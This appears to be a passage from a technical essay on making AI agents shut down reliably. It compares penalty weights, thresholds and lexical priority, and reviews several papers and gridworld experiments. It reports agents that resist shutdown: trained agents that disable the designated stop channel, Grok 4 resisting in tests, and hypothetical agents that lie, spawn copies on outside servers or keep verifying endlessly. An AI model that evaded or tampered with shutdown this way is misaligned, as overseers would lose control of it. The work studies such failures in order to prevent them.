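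Even with the bonus, the agent may prefer one instruction to the other. It gets γ for obeying either one, but an order to stay on may also let it finish a job worth 100. Benavoli and colleagues treat the instruction as given, much as the threshold rule assumes the agent can't influence the button.

### Five utilities with gaps between their weights

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* applies the idea to a set of safety aims. The agent ranks five utilities, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The weights are far enough apart that the agent never gives up a safety aim for the sake of the task. In the single-round version, the agent can carry out an action at once, propose it and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off.

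| Utility | Value | Weight in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting at once or switching off | α₁ = 34 |
| U₂, switch access | Minus any change in the chance that the off-switch works | α₂ = 30 |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ = 22 |
| U₄, caution | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as the power supply | α₄ = 21 |
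| U₅, task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B | α₅ = 1 |

Besides descending in order, the weights have to satisfy three conditions:

W1: α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅

W2: α₃ > α₄/2 + B·α₅

W3: α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)·α₅

W1 makes waiting better than acting at once, even if the agent that waits also lies, causes the greatest possible side effects and gets the worst task result. W2 does the same for telling the truth. W3 makes avoiding even the mildest side effect the agent could cause, whose value on U₄ is c_min, worth more than the whole range of the task utility.

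Nayebi turns these conditions into margins, which measure how much the agent loses by breaking each rule:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2B·α₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2B·α₅

Δ₃ = |c_min|·α₄ − 2B·α₅

With B = 1 and c_min = −0.1, the example weights give margins of 68 − 44 − 21 − 2 = 1, 44 − 21 − 2 = 21, and 2.1 − 2 = 0.1. All three are positive, so an agent that maximises the sum perfectly always waits, tells the truth and avoids side effects.

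A real agent will have learned its utilities imperfectly and will plan imperfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned sum and ε_ctrl the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one. Nayebi proves that the chance of breaking any of the three rules is at most Cε, where

C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃ and ε = ε_ctrl + 4·ε_model

In the example, C = 1 + 0.048 + 10, or about 11, and nearly all of it comes from Δ₃. If ε_model and ε_ctrl are both 0.001, then ε is 0.005 and the chance of a failure is at most about 5.5%.

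The weights also multiply the errors, so this is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the agent plans perfectly but each of its five learned utilities may be off by 0.001. Since the weights add up to 108, the weighted sum may be off by 0.108. Then ε is 0.432 and the bound on the failure probability is 4.8, which rules out nothing because it is above 1. Wider gaps between the weights help. With weights of 400, 300, 200, 100 and 1, C drops to about 0.13, and errors of 0.0001 in each utility give a bound of about 5%. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't help, because the errors grow as fast as the margins.

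The theorem also requires the error to stay below ε_model in every possible history. The mean-squared error mentioned in the paper's abstract is an average, so it can be small even if the agent is badly wrong in the few rare situations where people are most likely to need an off-switch.

When c_min is small, W3 requires α₄ to be much larger than α₅. In the 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi suggests rounding every side effect up to the next multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.5 and B = 1, α₄ has to exceed only 4 times α₅ instead of 20 times. But the agent then treats a side effect of 0.01 as 0.5, so it will avoid harmless changes as firmly as serious ones. Nayebi also suggests penalising only the part of a side effect that exceeds some allowance. This resembles a threshold, but a side effect just above the allowance would again have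 a tiny penalty.

The weight on switch access, α₂, doesn't appear in W1, W2 or W3. Nayebi's proof assumes that waiting never disables the switch, so U₂ is 0 for every agent that waits. A person's approval therefore has to prevent much of what the shutdown score would prevent under a threshold. In the computing job, the agent would propose running copies on outside servers and wait. If the person agreed without realising that the copies might ignore a shutdown command, deference alone wouldn't prevent the loss of control. U₂ is also an imperfect substitute for v_S because it penalises changes in both directions. An agent that repaired a faulty switch, raising its chance of working from 0.50 to 0.95, would be penalised as much as one that lowered the chance by the same amount.

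### The condition for many rounds

Over many rounds, the agent adds up the weighted sums from every round and counts later rounds for less. A reward one round away counts for d times its full value, a reward two rounds away for d², and so on. (Nayebi calls this discount factor γ.) Breaking a rule now could change the agent's reward in every later round. The reward in one round is at most

B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B·α₅

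in size, so it can change by at most 2·B_max. The later changes together are worth at most 2·B_max · d/(1 − d). Nayebi's many-step theorem assumes that each margin is larger than this:

Δ_j > 2·B_max · d/(1 − d)

The condition holds only for small discount factors. Since |c_min| is at most 1, Δ₃ is less than α₄. The first four weights are in descending order, so α₄ is less than a quarter of B_max. The condition therefore requires 2d/(1 − d) < 1/4, which means d must be below 1/9. Applying the condition to Δ₁ as well lowers this limit to 1/11. With c_min = −0.1, the argument from Δ₃ alone lowers the limit to 1/81, and with the example weights d must be below about 1/2,160.

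Nayebi gives a wider range, up to 1/3 when c_min is −1, based on how fast the margin and the later effects grow when α₄ alone increases. But α₁, α₂ and α₃ have to stay larger than α₄, so if α₄ increases a lot, they have to rise too, and B_max rises by about four times as much as α₄. The 2026 version keeps the same condition on the margins.

With a discount factor d below 1/9, a reward two rounds away counts for at most about 1% of the same reward now. Designers of agents that plan ahead usually choose a value close to 1, such as 0.99. For larger values of d, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but this can't be a complete answer if the same clip applies in every round. If each round's reward lies between −M and M, breaking a rule can lower the current reward by at most 2M, while the later effects can reach 2M · d/(1 − d). The later effects can therefore match or exceed the immediate loss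 once d reaches 1/2, whatever M is. Shortening the run doesn't help much either, because even with two rounds, the same worst-case argument works only if d is below 1/8.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that fails it may still behave well. The proof allows for one bad action changing every later reward by the maximum amount, which would be unusual. Still, this case points to a real weakness in penalties over time. Suppose a lie would spare the agent three later rounds with the maximum side effects. With the example weights, the lie lowers the agent's reward by 2 × 22 = 44. At d = 0.99, avoiding the side effects adds about 62, so the agent lies. Larger weights don't prevent such trades, because they also raise the value of later safety rewards. A threshold applied at every step would rule out the forbidden action regardless of what the agent might gain from it later.

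Errors also add up quickly. The many-step bound on failures contains the sum 1 + 1/d + 1/d² + ..., with one term per round. With d below 1/9, this sum multiplies the effect of any error on the bound by more than 400 million over ten rounds. Only an agent with no errors in its utilities or its planning avoids this problem, because its failure probability is 0 for a run of any length.

Two further guarantees in the theorem are weaker than they first appear. The first concerns a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1 as people gradually lose control. If the agent breaks no rules, the chance that the meter passes 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 96%. The second is that people do at least as well with the agent as they would by switching it off at the start. The bound for this is informative only if the agent's expected task utility equals B, the highest possible value, in every safe history, and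 the bound then allows no error.

Nayebi's weighted sum is a single reward signal, yet it avoids the paper's own impossibility result for such signals. In the 2026 version, Nayebi credits the gaps between the weights, but the cap on rewards seems at least as important. The impossibility proof uses an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward, and no such action can exist if every reward stays within B_max.

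### Choosing between a penalty and a threshold

A penalty works better than a threshold when things have already gone wrong. In the earlier case, where recalling the copies from outside servers brings the shutdown score only to 0.70, a threshold agent needs a fallback rule. A penalty agent with k = 2,000 and a task range of 100 needs none, because it stays within 100/2,000 = 0.05 of the best available score, which here means at least 0.65.

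The same flexibility weakens the guarantee in less serious cases. If a network fault limits the best available score to 0.97, the agent may score 0.92 even though it could have scored 0.95. To prevent this, the designer would have to know about the fault beforehand and raise k to 5,000.

Penalties also remove the incentive to randomise. The total for a random mixture of actions is the average of their totals, so it can't exceed the highest of them. This holds even if a script makes the random choice inside a single action, a form of randomising that a threshold on each action doesn't prevent.

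Errors in the estimated shutdown scores lower the guaranteed score more under a penalty than under a threshold. If every estimate may be off by up to 0.03, an agent with a threshold of 0.95 has a true shutdown score of at least 0.92. Under a penalty with k = 2,000, the agent may overestimate the score of the action it chooses and underestimate the score of the safest one, so the two errors add up and the guarantee falls from 0.95 to 0.89.

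The case for a threshold is strongest when the task is open-ended. A designer can set θ without knowing the units of the task utility, how many jobs lie ahead, or how wrong U_N could be. A penalty weight depends on all of these, and a cautious guess about any of them pushes the agent towards doing nothing. These unknowns cause little trouble in a short job with a natural top score, such as passing as many of 100 software tests as possible, and a penalty is easier to build into ordinary training.

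A designer can also combine the threshold with the penalty. The agent first discards every action below θ, then maximises v_N + k · v_S over the rest, with a small k. In the earlier case where hourly checkpoints were worth 79.99 and running without checkpoints 80, k = 1 gives totals of 80.94 and 80.60, so the agent chooses hourly checkpoints. The weight can be this small because the threshold already guarantees the minimum, even if U_N is wrong.

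## What happens as the threshold approaches its maximum

A designer who worries about failed shutdowns may want to set θ as high as possible. Åslund and Carey mention this extreme to show that a suitable threshold exists. They write that as θ nears the value of a successful shutdown under U_S, which is 1 here, "the agent can only shut down". They don't elaborate, and this could describe two very different agents.

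### Shutting down on request, or shutting down regardless

The threshold rule concerns the chance of shutdown after a forced press. U_S never exceeds 1, so its expected value can equal 1 only if shutdown is certain. At θ = 1, the admissible actions are therefore those that make shutdown certain if the button is pressed. On this reading, the agent is free to work until somebody presses the button, and after that it can only shut down. If hourly checkpoints (C) had a shutdown score of exactly 1, the agent would choose them at θ = 1 and carry on with the task.

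The remark means something else if the constraint covers shutdown whether or not anyone asks for it. Åslund and Carey's appendix gives each action a probability of leading to a shutdown and doesn't mention a button press, which could suggest this reading. If operators press the button in one run in ten, and the agent always obeys but never stops unprompted, it shuts down in 10% of runs and fails any threshold above 0.1. To reach 0.95, it would also have to shut itself down in about 94% of the runs where nobody asked (0.85/0.9), and at θ = 1 in all of them. If it could influence its operators, it could also comply by getting them to press the button more often.

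The rule in the main post depends on whether the shutdown button has been pressed, so a threshold agent at θ = 1 may work until someone presses it. Some researchers have proposed deliberately building an agent that stops without a press.

### Agents built to seek shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. The designer puts barriers in its way and removes them once the AI has done its work, so that its easiest route to shutdown is to do what people ask. In one of their examples, the shutdown button is in a safe with cryptographic codes. The AI works in exchange for access to the safe as long as it can't hack, but if it learns to, it opens the safe and switches itself off, so the goal also acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

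Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the idea with two nested sandboxes (enclosures that limit what software can reach). The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can break out of it. The shutdown button is between the inner sandbox and a much stronger outer one. For example, if developers fear that the AI will gain open access to the web, they can set up a public website that shuts it down after a single visit, and tell it the address. Conitzer would also let the designer add a secondary objective, such as being helpful, for the AI to pursue if it fails to shut down.

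Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who use this design will never create a dangerous AI, and acknowledges that its four assumptions are strong. The first is that for every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is already enough to break out of the inner sandbox. The second is that developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger. The third is that this AI breaks out and presses the button at once, and the fourth is that the developers then stop building stronger ones. The fourth may be the hardest to meet, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has an obvious reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

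These designs drop the assumption that the agent can't influence the button. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent with too high a reward for shutdown might do harm to get the button pressed. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could notice such behaviour and correct it. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, the designers can build a new version and respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI almost off. That seems a fair answer for disturbing pictures, but it wouldn't help if the AI's first attempt did serious harm.

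Another weakness is that an agent whose goal is its own shutdown has no direct reason to care whether copies or helpers keep running after it stops. Conitzer warns that it might even launch other powerful AI systems first to make sure it shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build helpers that also seek shutdown, because unsafe helpers would threaten its plans just as they threaten people's. But the operators would still face that threat after the agent had stopped and no longer faced it.

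Goldstein and Robinson also concede that their AI may not be corrigible in the wider sense. If people tried to replace its goal, it might resist, because without the goal it would be less likely to shut down.

### Why θ = 1 may leave no admissible action

An agent under the threshold rule doesn't seek shutdown, but in the computing job it becomes almost as unproductive as one that does. It spends most of its time on verification (E) once θ is above 0.99, and it idles (F) once θ is above 0.999. At θ = 1 it could still do any useful work that was perfectly safe, but the table lists none.

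Idling scores 1 only because the example is simplified. Goldstein and Robinson call an agent "regular" if it gives some positive probability to every event that could happen. A regular agent allows for a broken cable between the button and its own computer, so it scores even idling slightly below 1. At θ = 1 it therefore has no admissible action, and its behavior depends entirely on the fallback.

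The best default fallback was to take the action with the highest shutdown score. That is reasonable in an emergency, but at θ = 1 a regular agent would be using the fallback all the time. It would maximise v_S, and might stop idling to test the cable, lay a second one and guard both. An agent with θ = 1 could therefore be busier and use more resources than one with θ = 0.95.

### Endless verification

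Soares and colleagues had this behaviour in mind when they warned against staying stoppable "at all costs". Goldstein and Robinson call the mechanism "entrenchment" and illustrate it with an AI whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. It makes a million and is 99.999% confident it has succeeded, but it can always raise its confidence a little by checking again or making more, so it continues until it competes with people for resources. Asking for exactly a thousand paperclips removes the reason to make more, but the AI may still count them over and over.

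They derive this from three assumptions: the AI maximises expected utility, it is regular, and its utility depends only on reaching at least its goal. An agent that maximises v_S meets all three. Its score depends only on whether it would shut down if the button were pressed, it can never be completely sure that it would, and it would give up anything else to make that even slightly more probable.

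Goldstein and Robinson think that AIs that seek shutdown are unlikely to entrench. Once such an AI has succeeded, it no longer exists and can't check anything. Nor can it wrongly believe it has succeeded, because an AI that is still thinking can tell that it hasn't shut down. Conitzer notes that this protection disappears if the button doesn't turn the AI off. An AI with the goal of pressing the button might then press it many times "just to be sure", or acquire resources to confirm that the first press worked.

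An agent that must stay *able* to shut down gets neither protection. It keeps running while it pursues this aim, possibly for years, and can easily be wrong about whether a future shutdown command would work.

A threshold below 1 prevents endless verification because the agent no longer maximises its shutdown score. Suppose each round of checks on the computing job cuts the remaining chance of a failed shutdown by nine-tenths and the remaining task value by a tenth. With hourly checkpoints, the chance of failure starts at 0.05 and the task value at 70, and the agent does only as many rounds as it needs to meet the threshold.

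| Tolerated chance of failure (1 − θ) | Rounds of checks | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 70 |
| One in a thousand | 2 | 57 |
| One in a million | 5 | 41 |
| One in a trillion | 11 | 22 |
| Zero | No number is enough | 0, from idling |

Real checks would be less effective, since they would run out of faults they can detect. Still, the example shows that the loss depends on how quickly checking works, and that a very strict threshold can allow some useful work even when a threshold of exactly 1 allows none. A designer who wants near-certainty should therefore state the failure rate they can accept, however small, rather than writing θ = 1.

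### From a growing weight to lexical priority

As its penalty weight increases, a weighted sum approaches the same extreme. For the computing job, the worst-case weight rises from 2,000 at a tolerated failure chance of 0.05 to 100 million at one in a million, and it grows without limit as the tolerance goes to zero.

For any two actions with different shutdown scores, some finite weight makes the agent prefer the one with the higher score. But if shutdown scores can be arbitrarily close together, or task values arbitrarily far apart, no single weight is enough for every pair. As k grows, the agent's ranking approaches lexical priority, which orders actions by shutdown score and uses task value only to break exact ties. Under this ranking, no gain in task value can make up for any loss in shutdown score.

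Lexical priority and a threshold of 1 lead to the same choice whenever some action has a shutdown score of 1. If no action does, the threshold rules out every action, whereas an agent with lexical priority takes the action with the highest shutdown score.

### The argument for infinitely distant utilities

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a shutdown command needs lexical priority. In ordinary decision theory, the act with the highest expected utility is always permissible, even if that act is evading a shutdown command. Evasion is ruled out at any stakes only if obedience is worth more than anything the AI could gain by disobeying.

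A finite bonus for following the human's instruction has to grow with the number of tasks, because a long enough list of tasks will outweigh any fixed bonus. This follows from the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, which means that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any given larger number. An infinite bonus would leave the AI unable to compare tasks.

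Their solution gives each option a pair of numbers instead of a sum. The first is 1 if the AI follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total task utility. The AI compares the second numbers only if the first are equal. Obeying with a task utility of 5, written (1, 5), therefore beats disobeying with a million, written (0, 1,000,000). If the AI obeys in both options, the one with more task utility wins, so (1, 70) beats (1, 50). Benavoli and colleagues call such preferences non-Archimedean because no number of completed tasks can add up to one act of obedience.

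The need for an infinite gap depends mainly on the assumption that task utilities can add up without limit. If a designer knows that there will be at most three tasks worth up to 100 each, a bonus of 301 has the same effect as an infinite gap. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, for a single task, the finite bonus and the pair of numbers rank all the options identically. A finite bonus can also be enough when the number of tasks is unknown, as long as their total value is limited. For example, if each task counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth at most 10,000, so a bonus of 10,001 is enough.

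The argument therefore shows that a designer needs infinitely distant utilities, or some other way of keeping the two criteria apart, if nobody can put a limit on what the AI might gain by disobeying. Åslund and Carey gave up on a weighted sum under the same condition, which is realistic for a system that may run for years on tasks its designers didn't foresee. The argument doesn't show that every obedient AI needs infinitely distant utilities.

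### When every action carries some risk

Benavoli and colleagues also assume that shutting down always works, so the first number in each pair is exactly 1 or 0. Many options share the same first number, and the AI can choose between them by task utility.

Such ties almost disappear if the first number is a probability. Suppose the computing job can run on either of two schedules:

- The first has a shutdown score of 0.95 and a task value of 70.
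- The second has a shutdown score of 0.950001 and a task value of 1.

An agent with lexical priority picks the second schedule. It gives up 69 units of task value for a one-in-a-million improvement, which an agent with a penalty weight of 2,000 would value at 0.002 units. Since estimates with many decimal places are rarely equal, the first criterion decides nearly every choice and U_N has almost no effect. The agent then has the same incentive to verify endlessly as one that maximises v_S alone.

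Benavoli and colleagues recognise that other rules have this problem. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that gives strict priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive out for coffee. They consider shutdown easier to handle because the instruction is fairly clear and people can prepare for its consequences. For example, a qualified pilot can take over when someone switches off an aircraft's autopilot.

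That answers the worry that stopping might be harmful, but an attempt to stop may still fail. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law deals with interrupting machines, Perez (2026) notes that several parties may control different parts of an AI agent's work, so a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere. Perez also finds that laws rarely specify what counts as a safe state after a stop. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping.

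Infrastructure can restore ties between actions' shutdown scores by making shutdown equally reliable whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent works inside a sealed computer with a circuit breaker that fails once in a million presses, and the agent cannot change that rate. Every action then has the same shutdown score, so an agent with lexical priority maximises U_N. This is a good arrangement where it is possible, but it requires that the agent be unable to take the actions that made shutdown a problem, such as starting copies on outside servers.

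The designer can also create ties by rounding. If the agent rounds the shutdown scores in the computing job to two decimal places, mostly verification (E) ties with idling (F) at 1.00, and the agent chooses E for its higher task value (10 versus 0). If it rounds to the nearest 0.2, hourly checkpoints (C) and continuous checkpoints (D) also score 1, and the agent chooses C. In this example, rounding to the nearest 0.2 has the same effect as a threshold of 0.9, because every score of at least 0.9 rounds to 1.

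The threshold rule can be seen as a form of lexical priority whose first criterion has only two values: an action passes θ or fails it. No task value can make up for failing, and all the actions that pass are tied on that criterion. The rule keeps what Benavoli and colleagues want from an infinite gap but tolerates a stated amount of risk, so the agent can still do its job.

Small probabilities are a bigger problem for Conitzer's proposal, because it puts shutdown first and usefulness second. To keep the AI from spending all its time looking for a way out of the sandbox, Conitzer suggests making it clearly best to give up after a short attempt. But if shutdown always comes first, a one-in-a-billion chance that another hour of trying would succeed is reason enough to continue. The AI should turn to its task only if further attempts would add nothing to its chance of shutting down, or if the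 task is itself the best route to shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson rely on the second condition, because their AI does useful work in order to be switched off.

### A company rule that puts human control first

Microsoft has written a ranking of this kind for its own AI models. The company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026 that sets behavioural boundaries for these models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bans certain actions outright, and Microsoft has asked for feedback on its principles (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

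*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if they can complete it only by working around the rules. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training.

This has the form of lexical priority, because a model has no more permission to break the rules when a task is more valuable. It is also more practical than a strict ranking of probabilities, because most ways to write a report or fix a program break no rule. These options tie on the first criterion, so the model can choose the most useful one.

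A written ranking only helps if the model follows it. Conitzer warns that a language model trained to always complete every objective may respond to a ranked pair of objectives by postponing shutdown until it has achieved the lower one. The shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues are more encouraging, since Grok 4 almost stopped resisting once its instructions put shutdown above everything else. But those instructions covered only a command the model could plainly see, not earlier choices such as whether to start a process that might be hard to stop later.

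For such choices, developers who apply a ranking like Microsoft's would have to decide how much risk to human control a model may accept during ordinary work. If they allow none, a model that takes the ranking literally could hardly start a program or send an email, because either might slightly reduce someone's ability to stop it. Allowing any risk amounts to setting a threshold below 1.

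## What the constraint costs in task performance

A threshold below 1 leaves the agent free to work, but it may rule out the action that is best for the task. The cost of the constraint is the best task value without it minus the best task value with it:

cost(θ) = (highest v_N of any action) − (highest v_N of any action with v_S ≥ θ)

This cost never falls as θ rises. Every action that passes a higher threshold also passes a lower one, so raising θ can only remove actions. The best of the remaining actions can't have a higher task value than the best of the larger set, so the cost stays the same or goes up. (If no action passes, the cost depends on the fallback.)

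### The price of reliability

In the computing job, the loss in task performance rises from 0 to 20, 30, 50, 90 and then 100 as θ passes the shutdown scores of successive actions. The last column below shows each increase in this loss divided by the accompanying gain in shutdown probability.

| Change of action | Total cost after the change | Added cost | Added shutdown probability | Price per unit of probability |
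|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 20 | 20 | 0.40 | 50 |
| B to C | 30 | 10 | 0.35 | about 29 |
| C to D | 50 | 20 | 0.04 | 500 |
| D to E | 90 | 40 | 0.009 | about 4,444 |
| E to F | 100 | 10 | 0.001 | 10,000 |

Raising the threshold θ lowers task performance in steps, so some increases cause no further loss. The agent saves hourly checkpoints and loses 30 units whether θ is 0.65 or 0.95. A designer with accurate estimates might as well choose 0.95, which would also exclude an unforeseen, overvalued action with a score of 0.70.

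The last gains in reliability require giving up the most task value per unit of probability, partly because a safeguard that removes a fixed share of the remaining failures prevents fewer of them with each use. In the earlier example of repeated checks, each round removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures and a tenth of the remaining task value. The first round reduces task value by 7 units and adds 0.045 to the shutdown score, a loss of about 156 units per unit of probability. The second reduces it by 6.3 units but adds only 0.0045, a loss of 1,400 units per unit of probability. This ratio rises ninefold with each round.

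Another reason is that a sensible designer first uses the safeguards that reduce task performance least. By the time an agent is 99% likely to stop, the remaining failures are probably hard to find or can't be fixed without a larger loss in performance.

But the performance lost per unit doesn't have to rise at every step. It is lower from B to C than from A to B, because hourly checkpoints fix most of the problem at once. A good circuit breaker might take an agent from 0.50 to 0.999 with almost no loss in performance.

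### A weaker promise about the task

Under the threshold rule, Åslund and Carey's robust optimisation incentive requires only that the agent do the task as well as the admissible actions allow. It sets no minimum performance, so an agent that idles at θ = 1 fully satisfies it.

They say the agent may score "very poorly" on U_N, for example in an environment where shutdown and the task always conflict, because they expect it always to favour shutdown there. This seems too pessimistic for a threshold below 1. In the computing job, the two goals conflict at every step, but at θ = 0.95 the agent still gets 70 of the 100 available units. The loss in task performance depends on how much task value the agent has to give up to reach θ, which can be small even when the goals conflict at every step.

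### Where the cost is large and where it is zero

The constraint doesn't reduce task performance when an action that is best for the task also passes the threshold. An agent that renames photographs in a sealed folder can stop after any photograph, so the threshold rules out nothing it would otherwise do. The task itself can also reward the precautions that the threshold requires. If the machines in the computing job crashed often enough, an agent whose only goal was to finish would save checkpoints anyway.

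The constraint reduces task performance more when an irreversible step starts a process that no later command can halt. Sending an email is irreversible but leaves nothing running, whereas an agent that makes a compound in one large batch may have no safe way to stop the reaction for hours. Making the compound in ten small batches would give the agent nine chances to stop in between, but it would have to clean ten vessels.

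The constraint hurts performance on delegated work because a stop command has to reach every helper. Suppose an agent can split its work among helpers, each of which independently passes on a stop command with probability 0.99. Five helpers all stop with probability 0.951 and six with probability 0.941, so a threshold of 0.95 allows at most five. If the job could have used fifty, the agent has to work with a tenth of that number. To use all fifty, it would need helpers that fail only about once in a thousand commands.

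The constraint reduces performance more on long jobs, because dividing the allowed risk among more decisions raises the threshold for each one. Suppose an agent runs the computing job several times and the designer wants a 0.95 chance that shutdown never fails. If the risk is divided equally among the runs, a single run has a threshold of 0.95 and loses 30 units of performance. With five runs, each needs a threshold of 0.99 and loses 50 units. With fifty, each needs 0.999 and loses 90. With more than fifty runs, the agent idles through all of them.

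### Preparing to stop and preparing for a new goal

Åslund and Carey contrast preparing to stop, which takes limited work, with preparing for a new goal, which may never end. This difference also affects the cost. Suppose the agent has 100 hours. Arranging a clean stop takes five, and further hours of preparation add almost nothing. Now suppose the button instead switches the agent to making chairs, and each hour it spends collecting wood beforehand lets it make one more chair after a press. If the agent maximises a sum in which an extra chair counts for more than an hour of its present work, it spends all 100 hours collecting wood.

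A threshold would limit this, since an agent that has to be ready to make 40 chairs stops after 40 hours. But the designer then has to justify choosing 40 rather than 60. The number of chairs has no natural maximum to guide that choice, whereas shutdown has a maximum of 1, and a designer can say how far below it they are willing to go.

If the agent maximises its readiness to stop, its checks never end either, and the contrast disappears. Designers can often avoid the harder problem by shutting the agent down and giving it the new goal before they restart it. The agent then can't prepare for the new goal before the shutdown, but it never has to divide its time between two jobs.

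### How much an agent should spend on staying stoppable

Soares and colleagues left open how much effort an agent should put into staying under control as it grows. Under the threshold rule, the agent should put in whatever effort it takes to reach θ and none after that. The agent needs no further guidance, but the designer still has to decide whether reaching θ is worth that effort.

If the operators need to stop one run in a hundred, choosing continuous checkpoints (D) over hourly ones (C) loses 20 units in each of the other 99 runs, an average of 19.8 per run. It prevents a failed shutdown in 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 of runs. The change is worthwhile only if a failed shutdown does more than 19.8/0.0004 = 49,500 units of harm, about 500 times the value of the whole job. The same calculation gives a break-even harm of about 2,800 units for moving from B to C and 440,000 for moving from D to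 E.

For an ordinary computation on the company's own machines, hourly checkpoints look sufficient. If the agent controls a power station, a failed shutdown could easily cause harm 500 times greater than the job's value, so D or E may be well worth using. A single threshold for every job would therefore waste effort on some jobs and leave others too risky.

The designer should do this calculation before the agent starts. If the agent did it for each action, it would weigh the chance of shutdown against U_N again, and a large enough error in U_N would outweigh the chance of shutdown.

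A loss of task utility may not make people worse off. Suppose U_N values copies on outside servers (A) at 100 because it omits the harm they do, and their true value is −500. If U_N correctly values hourly checkpoints at 70, a threshold of 0.95 that makes the agent use them instead of A lowers U_N by 30 but leaves people 570 units better off. If U_N values A at 10,000, the apparent loss rises to 9,930, and people still gain 570. A company that judged its agent by U_N alone would then see a strong case for removing a threshold that was protecting people.

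If U_N is right, people do lose the 30 units. To find out whether it is, designers could run the agent without the threshold in a safe copy of its environment and have people judge a sample of its actions by a standard other than U_N.

### What a ban on refusing shutdown cost in experiments

Hudson's gridworld experiments measured how much a hard rule about shutdown lowered task performance. Each agent had to reach a goal by a path that crossed two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile was a designated channel, whose requests the agent should accept. The other represented interference that the agent could properly avoid. Each tile had a button that disabled it. Hudson's five designs included a standard agent, which could refuse requests from the designated tile, and one that could not. The table shows how many of the 64 trained agents of each kind reached the goal.

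| Tiles working at the start | Standard agent | Agent unable to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.5% | 48.4% |
| Designated tile only | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Other tile only | 98.4% | 62.5% |
| Neither | 100% | 100% |

The ban lowered the success rate by 39 percentage points with both tiles working and by 19 points with only the designated tile working, and it did not make the agents easier to stop. In these two settings, respectively, 62.5% and 79.7% of the agents that couldn't refuse pressed the button that disabled the designated tile. They accepted shutdown in 0% and 1.6% of runs, less often than the standard agents.

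A threshold could fail in the same way if the designer defined a "press" as the request reaching the agent. An agent that cut the channel would still score 1, because it would obey any request that got through. A designer who expects agents to tamper with the channel should therefore define a press as the operator's decision to stop the agent, so that cutting the channel lowers v_S.

In the third row of the table, the designated tile was disabled, so no request that the agent had to accept could arrive. The ban therefore excluded nothing useful and in principle should not have lowered performance, but the agents still did 36 points worse than the standard ones. The shortfall must come from what they learned in training, perhaps because their training runs ended early more often and gave them less practice. A real constraint may likewise lower performance by more than the difference between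 the best an agent could do with and without it.

In a second experiment, agents picked fruit for 32 steps, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to change their behaviour. Where fruit was plentiful, agents that couldn't refuse the change picked 5.4 ripe fruits, 33% fewer than the 8.1 picked by standard agents. Where fruit was scarce, they picked 4.7, 43% fewer than the standard agents' 8.1.

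The fruit counts seem to cover only the time before an agent's behaviour changed, which would account for much of the difference. Where fruit was scarce, the agents' behaviour changed in 64.5% of runs, after about 11 steps. Losing the other 21 steps in those runs would by itself reduce the harvest by about 43%. Where fruit was plentiful, by the same calculation, the lost steps account for about 21 of the 33 percentage points, and the rest probably comes from the agents' detours around supervised fruit.

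These percentages are not reliable forecasts for other agents, because the networks were small, the agents could do little except move, and the rule banned refusal without requiring any level of shutdown ability. But the results suggest that a badly chosen constraint can reduce an agent's performance by a third and leave it as hard to stop as before.

### A transformation that promises no cost

The remedy that Hudson presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026 is to score each action as if the agent had refused correction. It works for almost any goal, and Hudson's aim was to avoid any loss of performance. In full, the method has four parts:

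1. The agent gets a real ability to refuse any request at no cost. Every action now includes a choice to accept or refuse.
2. For each action, the agent predicts the total reward it would earn under its original goal if it took that action and refused all requests.
3. The agent receives this predicted total as an immediate reward, whether it has chosen to accept or refuse, plus a small bonus δ for accepting.
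4. The agent cares only about this immediate reward. It receives the reward after choosing an action but before the action takes effect, so it can't gain by tampering with its goal afterwards.

An example in which only the designated tile works shows why this removes the detour. As in Hudson's experiment, reaching the goal is worth 32, each step reduces that value by 5%, a request arrives with probability 0.9, and δ is 8. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and pressing the button adds four more.

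| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

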